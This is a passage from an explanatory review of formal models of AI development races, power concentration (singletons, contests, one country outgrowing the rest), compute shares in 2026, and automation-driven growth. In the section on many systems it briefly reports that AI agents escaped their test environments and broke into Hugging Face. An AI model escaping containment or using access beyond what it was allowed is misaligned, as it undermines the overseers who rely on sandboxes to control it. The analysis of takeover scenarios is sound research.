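More transparency can also do harm earlier if firms distrust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh's companion model from July 2026, a firm that stops cannot start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. Each firm also fears that the other may be irrational and never stop. With time again measured in years, the hazard in the paper's example is so high that even a belief of about 8% that the rival is rational can be enough for a firm to stop.

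| Average delay before news of a stop arrives | Result |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Both firms may stop together at an agreed date, or race until disaster |
| Between 7 months and 2.3 years | Rational firms race until disaster |
| Less than 7 months | Rational firms are very likely to stop |

When firms are slow to learn what their rivals are doing, a firm loses a lot by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so it may as well stop on the agreed date. If they learn somewhat faster, a firm loses less by waiting, so each prefers to let the other stop first, and the agreement collapses. If they learn very quickly, a firm can stop first without losing much, because a rational rival will soon see it and follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than no improvement.

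### Trading knowledge for restraint

In a preliminary paper, Stafford and Trager consider a different bargain, in which a leading state shares technology with a laggard that agrees not to race. In their model, two states decide in each period whether to do research. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both. It also produces ordinary advances in AI and may eventually lead to a transformative system, which benefits the state that builds it first and harms the other.

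Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something new, the leader hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes. Both sides have fewer accidents, the leader is sure to build the transformative system first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology.

When ordinary advances are not worth much, a large enough gap prevents a race, because a laggard with little hope of winning accepts the deal or gives up. But when they are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep doing research, *The IAEA Solution* shows that preventing a race may require a gap that is neither too large nor too small. In one example, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard would rather try to overtake. If the leader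 is three or more ahead, it is so confident of winning that it would rather stop sharing.

Higher stakes can make this bargain easier. In this example, when Stafford and Trager reduce the laggard's loss from defeat from four times the cost of research to just the cost of research, the bargain fails at every gap between leader and laggard. The leader would also suffer this loss if it were overtaken, so reducing it gives the leader less reason to share technology with its rival. In several one-shot models, making defeat more bearable encouraged restraint, but a government that did this could weaken a technology-sharing agreement.

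Paying the laggard in cash is sometimes less reliable than sharing technology with it. The leader keeps advancing while the laggard stands still, so the laggard's threat to resume racing weakens, and the leader will eventually stop paying. If the laggard foresees this, it may refuse the deal. Sharing technology keeps the threat credible. The deal can sometimes hold even if the leader cannot observe the laggard's research, because secret research still costs money and an accident would expose it.

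Stafford and Trager compare this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to develop them, and the treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The comparison is open to dispute. Dane Swango argues that the United States had not committed itself to such a trade when the treaty was signed, and some studies find that civilian assistance makes states more likely to pursue weapons. Security guarantees from allies also helped persuade countries not to build nuclear weapons.

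A narrower gap between rivals may also be dangerous. In a related model, from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

### What one laboratory's restraint achieves

Gan leaves out responses over time, since each of the three laboratories in his model keeps to a fixed research share, but he can measure why that share is so high. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up. If the laboratories decided jointly, they would accept another month of delay whenever it lowered the total hazard by at least 0.25%, their monthly discount rate. A laboratory deciding alone demands a much larger reduction:

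N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 0.75% + 7.5% = about 8.3%

Here *N* is the number of laboratories and *r* is the discount rate. κ (kappa) is 0.075 and measures how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning the commercial prize. π is the prize's share of the total value at stake, which Gan sets at one half. Discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points to the total. Another 0.5 points arise because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and the remaining 7.5 points come from competition for the prize.

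Gan then removes the two causes separately.

| Conditions | Computing power used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 75% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| Each laboratory counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Common rule for all laboratories | 0.06% | 6% |

The figure for the common rule assumes that safety research stays at 5% of computing power. If the rule also raises that share to 25%, the figure falls to about 4%.

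Removing the contest for the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only the last 39% if the laboratories already count all the hazard they add. The average is 65%. Neither figure alone is the contest's true share, because the contest and the laboratories' failure to count that hazard multiply each other's effects. When Gan assumes that racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the figures fall to 69%, 20% and 44%. Whether the prize is the main problem therefore depends on how dangerous the technology is.

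The 50% research share also depends heavily on the value Gan chose for κ. Halving κ lowers the share to 8%, and doubling it raises the share to 95%, the most the model allows. A fairly modest change in how much customers reward the first company to arrive would therefore push the race to a corner solution.

If one laboratory alone adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which achieves 27% of the improvement the rule would bring if it bound everyone. Gan notes that these results could change if laboratories used strategies that respond to observed leads. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one firm's slowdown can begin a lasting period of restraint, but only if its rival is prepared to slow down too.

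Countries may also run out of time to respond to a rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, considers agreements on restraint between countries that might secretly cheat. Monitoring must deter cheating without costing more than either country gains from cooperating. The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it needs. In the paper's example, voluntary cooperation becomes unsustainable after about 19 months, which can happen before the gap in capability closes. Cheaper monitoring or a faster response would extend that period.

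## Does one actor end up in control?

The winner of an AI race might use its lead to take control of everyone else. Formal models usually reach this corner either because rivals fight over resources until the strongest has nearly all of them, or because one economy outgrows the others without a fight.

### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom describes a singleton as a single highest authority that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. It could still contain as much variety as a liberal democracy does. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

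Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. One of his reasons is that people have organized themselves on an ever larger scale, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies. He expects better surveillance to make a singleton easier to create, and cryptography to make some kinds of singleton harder to create.

A single actor can have a decisive strategic advantage before any singleton exists. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) follows Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in defining the term as a level of advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor with this advantage might choose not to use it, and countries could form a singleton by treaty even if none of them had it. Most models show only how an actor could get the advantage.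 Whether it would then take control depends on its aims and on what others would do to stop it.

### Contests over resources

Suppose two actors put resources *x* and *y* into a contest. A common formula for the first actor's share of the prize is

share = x^m ÷ (x^m + y^m)

This contest success function is like the one Emery-Xu and colleagues use, except that it depends on the ratio of the rivals' scores instead of the gap between them. Again, *m* is the decisiveness of the contest. The table shows the share won by an actor that starts with twice its rival's resources. The last column shows its share after three contests, where each rival puts everything it won into the next contest.

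| Decisiveness (m) | Share after one contest | Share after three contests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.89 | More than 0.9999 |
| 10 | 0.999 | More than 0.9999 |

Each contest raises the ratio between the rivals to the power *m*. If *m* is below 1, the rivals drift back toward equality. If it is above 1, even a small lead grows until one actor has almost everything, much as an early lead decides the outcome in Arthur's model of lock-in. So the same formula can produce an interior solution or a corner, depending on the value of *m*, which the modeler has to choose.

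Some modelers read the formula as each actor's chance of winning everything. On that reading, one actor ends up in control whatever the value of *m*, the decisiveness of the contest. When *m* is 0.5, the weaker rival has a 41% chance of being that actor. A modeler therefore has to decide whether a loser survives with something before using *m* to predict whether several powers will last.

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, asks when several powers can coexist with no authority above them. He calls this condition anarchy and regards it as a spontaneous order rather than chaos. Examples in a later book version (2009) include struggles between countries, gang warfare in Chicago during Prohibition and animals defending their territory. In his model, each rival divides its effort between producing things and fighting over resources. Hirshleifer finds that anarchy lasts only if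 extra fighting brings sharply diminishing returns (a low *m*) and every rival's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive.

A simple example shows why both conditions matter. Two equal rivals hold 50 units of resources each, and whatever they spend on fighting produces no income. A rival that fights a little harder gains territory, which lets it support a larger army and gain more. If each chooses the level of fighting that gives it the highest income once their holdings have settled, both spend

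share of resources spent on fighting = m ÷ (2 − m)

| Decisiveness (m) | Spent on fighting | Income of each rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14% | 43 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33 |
| 0.75 | 60% | 20 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 9 |

As *m* approaches 1, rivals spend nearly all their resources on fighting. If each needs an income of 25 to survive, the arrangement already fails once *m* passes two-thirds. It can also fail when more rivals join. When *m* is 0.5, two rivals can survive on 33 each, but a third would cut each rival's income to 20, which is too little.

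Anarchy can fail without leading to a singleton. Hirshleifer thinks it can give way to a hierarchy or to a formless condition he calls "amorphy". A hierarchy might cover only one region and leave others independent.

For AI, the value of *m* would depend on what the rivals were fighting over and which weapons they had. A country with twice its rival's computing power could take little from that rival by force if both had nuclear weapons that would survive an attack. If AI allowed the stronger country to disable its rival's nuclear weapons, the same advantage might let it take nearly everything.

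### Outgrowing everyone else

The second route needs no fighting. Suppose one country has 20% of world output and grows by 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 10%. The country would produce half of world output after about 8 years, 90% after about 21 and 99% after about 36. The 30% rate is the threshold that *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses for explosive growth of the world economy.

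This example assumes a permanent difference in growth rates. Forethought offers a reason such a difference might arise. Once AI and robots can do every kind of work, a country can turn output into more labor, which produces more output. Growth might then speed up as the economy gets larger. In the simplest version, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so the bigger country grows faster.

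Two trading blocs with 60% and 40% of world output would keep those shares if both grew at the same constant rate. If they instead followed the proportional rule and started out growing at 6% and 4% a year, the larger bloc would have 69% of output after 10 years and 86% after 15. It would reach 99% during the seventeenth year, shortly before the formula gives it infinite output.

No economy can do that, so the model applies only until growth runs into physical limits. Forethought expects other countries to catch up after that, because the leader would have nothing left to discover. A share of 99% might therefore be temporary. The leader could make it last by claiming resources in space, where nearly all of the sun's energy goes (less than a billionth reaches Earth). A country with 90% of world output could keep its position by taking a proportionate 90% of those resources.

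Trade makes the first step harder. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it stopped trading, the countries that produce the rest could form a larger bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else by this route. Forethought thinks the country that leads in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and the United States and its allies already produce more than half.

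Such a bloc might not stay together. If 51 of 100 equal members can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this may prefer that no one is left behind in the first place. Forethought thinks that a common ideology could overcome this fear, and that a single country would not have the problem because its government could stop regions from breaking away.

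### When others can copy the leader

Forethought finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to its own argument. The leader has to make discoveries, but everyone else can copy them. Suppose the rest of the world can always use the technology that the leader had a certain number of years earlier. It will eventually grow as fast as the leader while staying that many years behind. If technology accounts for all growth and the leader starts with 20% of output,

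leader's output ÷ output of the rest = 0.25 × growth during the lag

where growth during the lag is the number of times the leader's output multiplies in that period. The table gives the share at which the leader stops gaining.

| Lag | Output grows 30% a year | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 7 months | 23% | 27% | 97% |
| 2 years | 30% | 50% | More than 99.9% |
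| 10 years | 78% | 99.6% | More than 99.9% |

Copying always keeps the leader's share below one, but it protects the other countries only if the lag is short compared with the time output takes to double. Forethought thinks labor and physical equipment might eventually double in weeks. In such an economy, a delay that hardly matters today would leave the followers with almost nothing.

There are good reasons to expect copying. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Buyers of chips and robots can take them apart to learn how they work. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, so their systems might show German workers how to build better robots in German factories. To prevent this, a government would have to ban profitable sales to friendly countries. Forethought can imagine a small group banning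 such sales after a coup, or the United States and its allies banning sales to authoritarian countries by extending their export controls on AI chips.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects copying to become much harder. Once AI systems do the research inside a data center, no human employee would know the secrets, so a rival would have nobody to recruit as a spy. The commenter concludes that even a small nation could outgrow the rest if it had a large enough head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it. In the table, this would mean moving both down and to the right.

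A company would find it easier than a country to keep its technology to itself, but it would start much further behind. Forethought puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company with $1 trillion of equipment and a monopoly on the best AI could overtake the rest of the world in nine months if its equipment doubled every month. If it doubled once a year, which is closer to what Forethought first expected soon after AGI, overtaking would take almost nine years, and the company would have to keep its monopoly and hold off the government throughout. Forethought later came to think faster doubling was more likely than it had first estimated.

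### Many systems instead of one

Both kinds of model treat each side as one actor with one stock of power. K. Eric Drexler questions that assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), although Bostrom cites Drexler's 1985 book on nanotechnology when discussing how a breakthrough could produce a singleton. The 2019 report describes a more dispersed future, which Drexler calls comprehensive AI services. In this future, developers automate tasks one by one, including those in AI research, by building separate systems that each do a limited job with limited resources and then stop. Together, these services could do whatever a superintelligent agent could, but none of them would pursue its own goals in the wider world.

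In this picture, AI still speeds up its own development, but the improvement happens across an industry. A company that wanted a better translation system would use some AI services to design it and others to train and test it. No single program would improve itself in secret until it could overpower everyone else.

Political scientist Allan Dafoe similarly describes a global ecology of AI systems in his 2020 essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*. Some of these systems resemble agents, and others resemble services or corporations. They could surpass people at strategically important tasks, alone or in collaboration with humans. Dafoe treats this as one useful perspective alongside two others, a single superintelligence and AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity.

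Drexler's account depends on developers preferring limited services to agents that pursue longer plans, and events in 2026 count against that assumption. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments over the summer and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. But several companies have built capable agents, so the evidence still fits Dafoe's ecology.

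The number of AI systems is also a poor guide to how many people control them. One company could own 10,000 separate services, and two governments could each control half of a varied ecology of AI systems. Drexler and Dafoe give good reasons to doubt that a single AI system must take over, but those reasons are less reassuring about a single company or country taking control.

### How concentrated AI was in 2026

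The lag between leading and following models is the best available evidence about copying. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, finds that American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026.

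These gaps do not appear to be widening. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, released in July 2026 by the Chinese company Moonshot, beat the best American models in one set of coding tests. But the model trailed by a wide margin at exploiting security flaws, so the headline overstates the result. Comparisons of released models may also understate the lead of laboratories that keep their strongest systems for internal use.

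Computing power is a better guide to the difference in growth rates, since a country with more of it can do research faster and run more AI workers. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much as China, while Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the figure at about seven. One of China's largest AI data centers is Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of the site's cooling equipment to estimate that it has the capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (plausible range 36,000 to 141,000), or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee.

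The gap will probably last for some years. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) think export controls make it unlikely that Huawei will catch up by 2030. The main constraint now is a shortage of advanced memory. Epoch AI expects China to produce much more of it by 2028, but also expects Nvidia to extend its lead in how much computing each unit of memory supports.

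Research speed grows more slowly than computing power. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If speed grows with roughly the square root of computing power, as these figures suggest, a ninefold advantage would only triple it. Rivals can also cancel the advantage by stealing a model or by distilling it, which means training their own model on its answers. This may be why Chinese laboratories are only months behind despite the large gap in computing power.

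Within the United States, no laboratory is far ahead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025. The last three columns show the results of applying the contest formula, extended to five rivals, to those estimates.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Share if m = 1 | Share if m = 3 | Share if m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
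| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% | 44% | 71% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% | 33% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% | 14% | 2% |
| Meta | 996,000 | 16% | 8% | 0.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10% | 2% | Almost 0% |

OpenAI's narrow lead would give it most of the prize only in an extremely decisive contest. It may not have been the leader, because the estimate for DeepMind could be as high as 2.5 million. At that figure, a decisiveness of 10 would give DeepMind about 98% of the prize. The more decisive the contest, the harder it is to predict the winner from imperfect data.

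The answer changes somewhat if the contestants are the companies that own the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. OpenAI used about 11% of the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were running worldwide. Ownership has become more concentrated, but it is still divided among several companies.

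None of these figures measures how decisive a contest with advanced AI would be. Market data could help a little. If customers move to whichever laboratory is ahead and stay after it loses the lead, competition for revenue is highly decisive. Military contests are harder to judge. Their decisiveness depends on whether defenders with less computing power can still protect their networks and weapons, and countries keep most of the evidence about that secret.

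Researchers could learn more about copying by tracking the lag as AI systems take over more of the research. They would need access to unreleased models, since a laboratory could pull far ahead internally while the gap between public models stayed the same. They would also need to compare the lag with the growth rate. At 30% growth a year, a follower seven months behind has 86% of the leader's technological level, but if output doubled every month, the same follower would have less than 1%.

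## Does automation run until no human work is left?

Forethought's argument that one country could outgrow the rest starts after AI and robots have taken over every kind of work. Economists disagree about whether an economy would ever reach that corner, and about how much growth would change before it did. Much of the disagreement is about how machines' tasks combine with the tasks people still do.

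### Two tasks and one number

Task-based models treat production as a long list of tasks, such as tilling soil or checking an invoice. People or machines do each one, and a formula turns the completed tasks into output. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. For two equally important tasks, the usual formula is

output = (0.5 × A^ρ + 0.5 × B^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

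Suppose machines do task A and people do task B. As the machines improve, the amount of A rises from 1 while the amount of B stays at 1. The table gives output.

| Amount of task A | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 1.35 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

When σ is 0.5, output never exceeds 2, however good the machines get, but when σ is 2, output can grow without limit. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and economists call the scarcest ones weak links or bottlenecks. Michael Kremer's 1993 version is known as the O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

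The elasticity also determines people's share of income. When A reaches 100, that share is 99% if σ is 0.5 and 9% if σ is 2. Automation complicates this because it changes which tasks people do.

### How differences among tasks smooth the corner

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.3 but let people and machines substitute perfectly within each task, so each task goes entirely to whichever is cheaper. The economy can still change gradually because tasks switch to machines at different times.

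Suppose a person can do any task for $30, and a machine costs $60 per task on average. The table compares an economy where a machine costs $60 for every task with one where the cost is spread evenly from $10 to $110.

| Fall in machine costs | Tasks automated, same cost for all | Tasks automated, range of costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% |
| 25% | 0% | 30% |
| 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 60% | 100% | 65% |
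| 75% | 100% | 100% |

When all tasks are identical, the economy jumps from one corner to the other once machine costs have fallen by half. Varied tasks each still jump, but at different times, so the economy passes through every stage in between. A modeler who assumes identical tasks for convenience would therefore predict a sudden upheaval, even if variation among tasks would spread the change over many years. But even with varied tasks, the economy eventually reaches the corner where people have no tasks left if machine costs keep falling on every task.

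A firm switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because productivity on the task then grows as fast as machines improve, instead of as fast as people do.

### What automation has contributed since 1950

To measure that gain, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far each was automated in each decade. They call this their "heroic measurement". By this measure, the automated share for American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labor costs first.

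They then divide the growth of total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labor and capital, into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' extra rate of improvement

The baseline, which covers people getting better at their tasks and any gains that affect all tasks equally, is at most −0.1% a year. Machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying that gap by capital's average share of 0.35 and adding the baseline gives total growth of about 1.2% a year.

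If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, the machines' output would have become so plentiful that it earned almost nothing, as with task A when σ is 0.5. Capital's share would have fallen close to zero instead of reaching 42%, and the second part of the formula would have disappeared with it. Jones and Tonetti conclude that the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023.

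The exact figure depends heavily on σ. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, and a figure above 100% would mean that productivity had shrunk. If automation had been only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of their February 2026 talk, put automation's share of past growth at "around half", and Jones and Tonetti warn in the March draft that the numbers may change again.

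### How much growth is possible before the last task

Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks made up a share *s* of the economy's costs, output would be multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
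| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

When the automated share is 100%, output has no limit for any value of σ. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, which accounts for half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19%. The formula gives that figure when σ is 0.2. If σ were 0.75, the same AI would multiply output by eight.

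To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation raises output, the extra output funds research, and research improves machines, which leads to more automation. They simulate this loop with two calibrations. In the first, machines keep their historical advantage of 3.6 points a year, and economic growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, with an advantage of 9.5 points. Growth then approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

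In each calibration, Jones and Tonetti consider three ways automation could end. If machines eventually do everything, capital's share of income reaches 100%. If people always do the last 3% of tasks, capital's share falls to zero, and growth settles at 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. If the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it, capital's share stays near 36%. Small differences in what machines can do among the last few tasks therefore lead to opposite corner solutions or an interior one.

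Even the cautious calibration is close to an explosion. In the case where human tasks shrink without disappearing, long-run growth is

Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

where Φ (phi) measures the strength of the feedback loop. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. It is 2.06 in the computer calibration and 0.95 in the historical one, which with population growth of 1% implies eventual growth of 19% a year, although the economy takes more than a century to get there. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for Φ using their data:

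Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.7% ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ 3%

Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5, with the other figures unchanged, would lift this from just under 1 to 1.3, so the historical calibration would also end in an explosion. Estimates of how easily capital replaces labor often lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits on σ because the estimates include the effect of firms moving tasks from people to machines.

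### Models in which machines take over every task

A model can reach full automation without a high elasticity. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) also assumes that σ is below 1. It ranks tasks by the computing power a machine would need to do them, and the level of complexity that machines can handle rises exponentially. Whether automation is ever complete then depends on whether the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit. If it does, which is plausible because the brain's capacity is finite, machines reach that limit in finite time. If it doesn't, some tasks always remain for people.

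Their model shows why the last tasks matter so much for wages. In this example, the economy has one worker and σ = 0.5, and machines and people are equally good at any task machines can do. The table gives the worker's wage with 3 and with 30 units of capital.

| Tasks automated | Wage, 3 units of capital | Wage, 30 units of capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 75% | 1 | 9.5 |
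| 90% | 1 | 7.3 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

As more tasks are automated, wages first rise, because the worker concentrates on fewer tasks and each is worth more. With little capital, wages fall back long before automation is complete, because there aren't enough machines for all the tasks machines could do, and the worker ends up competing with them. More capital delays the fall but can't prevent it once every task is automated.

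Korinek and Suh simulate full automation in 20 years and in 5, timelines chosen to match Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate of when AGI might arrive. Wages collapse in both scenarios. In a third scenario, task complexity has no limit and a steady fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year, so wages rise forever. Korinek and Suh say their main focus is on "the edge cases". They also consider a society that reserves some jobs for people, such as judges and priests. With enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything.

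In Restrepo's model, every task has a finite computing cost, so machines take over all essential work once there is enough computing power. The timing depends on how much computing power is needed and how fast it grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10^22, so eight billion brains have 8,000 to 800,000 times as much. AI capacity would match that of the brains in 13 to 20 years if it doubled every year, or in 45 to 68 years if it grew by 22% a year, as in Bara's example. At that point, labor could still receive up to half of all income in Restrepo's fully automated economy.

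Restrepo's model also allows both smooth and sudden change. If computing power is scarce, firms automate a task only when it becomes worth the cost, and wages adjust gradually. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, they can automate a task as soon as a breakthrough makes it possible, and wages jump up or down.

Bara changes one assumption so that no finite amount of computing can automate some essential physical tasks, and labor then keeps a positive share of income. In his numerical example, physical tasks need a very large but finite amount of computing, and labor's share falls from 100% to 50% after about 12 years and to zero by year 100. The 50% comes from a Cobb-Douglas formula, which fixes the shares in advance. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1, labor's share would have risen toward 100% while people still did the physical work. Bara's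 example supports the claim that a permanent human task protects labor income, but it can't show how much.

In Epoch AI's simulation model, *GATE* (2025), the share of automated tasks depends on the computing power available to train and run AI. Investment buys more computing power, which automates more tasks and raises output, and the added output funds further investment. The user chooses how much computing power full automation requires, so this corner solution is partly an input. The list of tasks never changes, and displaced workers either move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the labor force for good. Epoch AI chose these two extremes to keep the analysis clear. It also left out productivity growth unrelated to AI, partly for "computational tractability".

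### When full automation leads to explosive growth

Full automation does not guarantee an explosion. Once machines can do everything, including making more machines, output is proportional to capital. A technical note by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving gives the resulting growth rate as

share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

With 20% of output invested and 5% depreciation, the economy would grow by 5% a year if each dollar of machines produced 50 cents of output annually, and by 35% if it produced $2. Growth explodes only if machines keep getting more productive, and even then land, energy or materials may run short. In Restrepo's model, all essential work is automated but growth doesn't explode, because it follows the growth of computing power, which he takes as given.

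According to Jones and Tonetti's summary, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) find that explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Their model fixes how productive people and machines are at each task, and automation follows a path set in advance. The result therefore depends on automation reaching every task needed to produce both goods and ideas.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models explosive growth with much less automation outside AI. In the model, better software speeds up research on hardware and other technologies, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these feedback loops are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces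 a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change the result if automation spreads quickly enough.

Trammell and Korinek review a range of models and find that automating production alone would greatly raise growth, but automating research alone might not. Automating software research could still have that effect if it soon led to automation elsewhere. A laboratory that fully automated its own research would therefore have met only one of the conditions for explosive economic growth, which would also depend on how fast its discoveries could automate factories and hospitals.

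Growth can also explode while people still have work. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that learn from data, including data about other tasks. Even in economies that head toward full automation, the human share of tasks eventually shrinks very slowly. It might, for example, fall to 10% after 90 years and to 1% only after 990. Yet growth explodes once capital can accumulate, and wages stagnate. The number of tasks left to people is therefore a poor guide to both growth and pay.

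### Objections to slow growth

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a response to Jones and Tonetti, argues that their model contains little that is specific to AI. In the model, ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies have strong incentives to work on bottlenecks. The model also has no separate stock of digital workers, which could grow quickly and relieve the shortage of human labor. Its parameters come from decades of data that contain little information about AI since the early 2020s.

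Strong incentives don't always bring quick results. In a talk in May 2026, Jones pointed to self-driving cars, which were still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race organized by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Digital workers would change his model's results a great deal if they could take over the tasks that people still do, but not much if they could do only the tasks that machines already do, since more of an abundant input adds little. The computer calibration partly addresses the complaint about old data, because it models what would happen if machines everywhere improved much faster than before. But it extrapolates from one industry's past pace of improvement and does not measure what AI can do now.

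A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but expects general-purpose robots to match typical human workers around 2030. It predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of a later version of the paper. It argues that σ stops mattering once human labor is no longer among the weak links. That is right about wages, but σ would still determine how much an energy shortage held back output, and the post expects energy to become a limit. The main disagreement is therefore about when robots will be able to rewire a building or care for someone with dementia, which a growth formula can't determine.

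Another objection is that the formula itself may produce the slow growth. A fixed σ below 1 puts a ceiling on output until automation is complete, and a value of 0.2 or 0.3 makes that ceiling low. Most tasks could become free without the economy growing very much. The modeler's choice of σ produces this result, just as choosing a σ above 1 produces an explosion. The forum post *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* argues that partial automation can still produce a temporary surge in growth, even if the slowest task eventually sets the growth rate.

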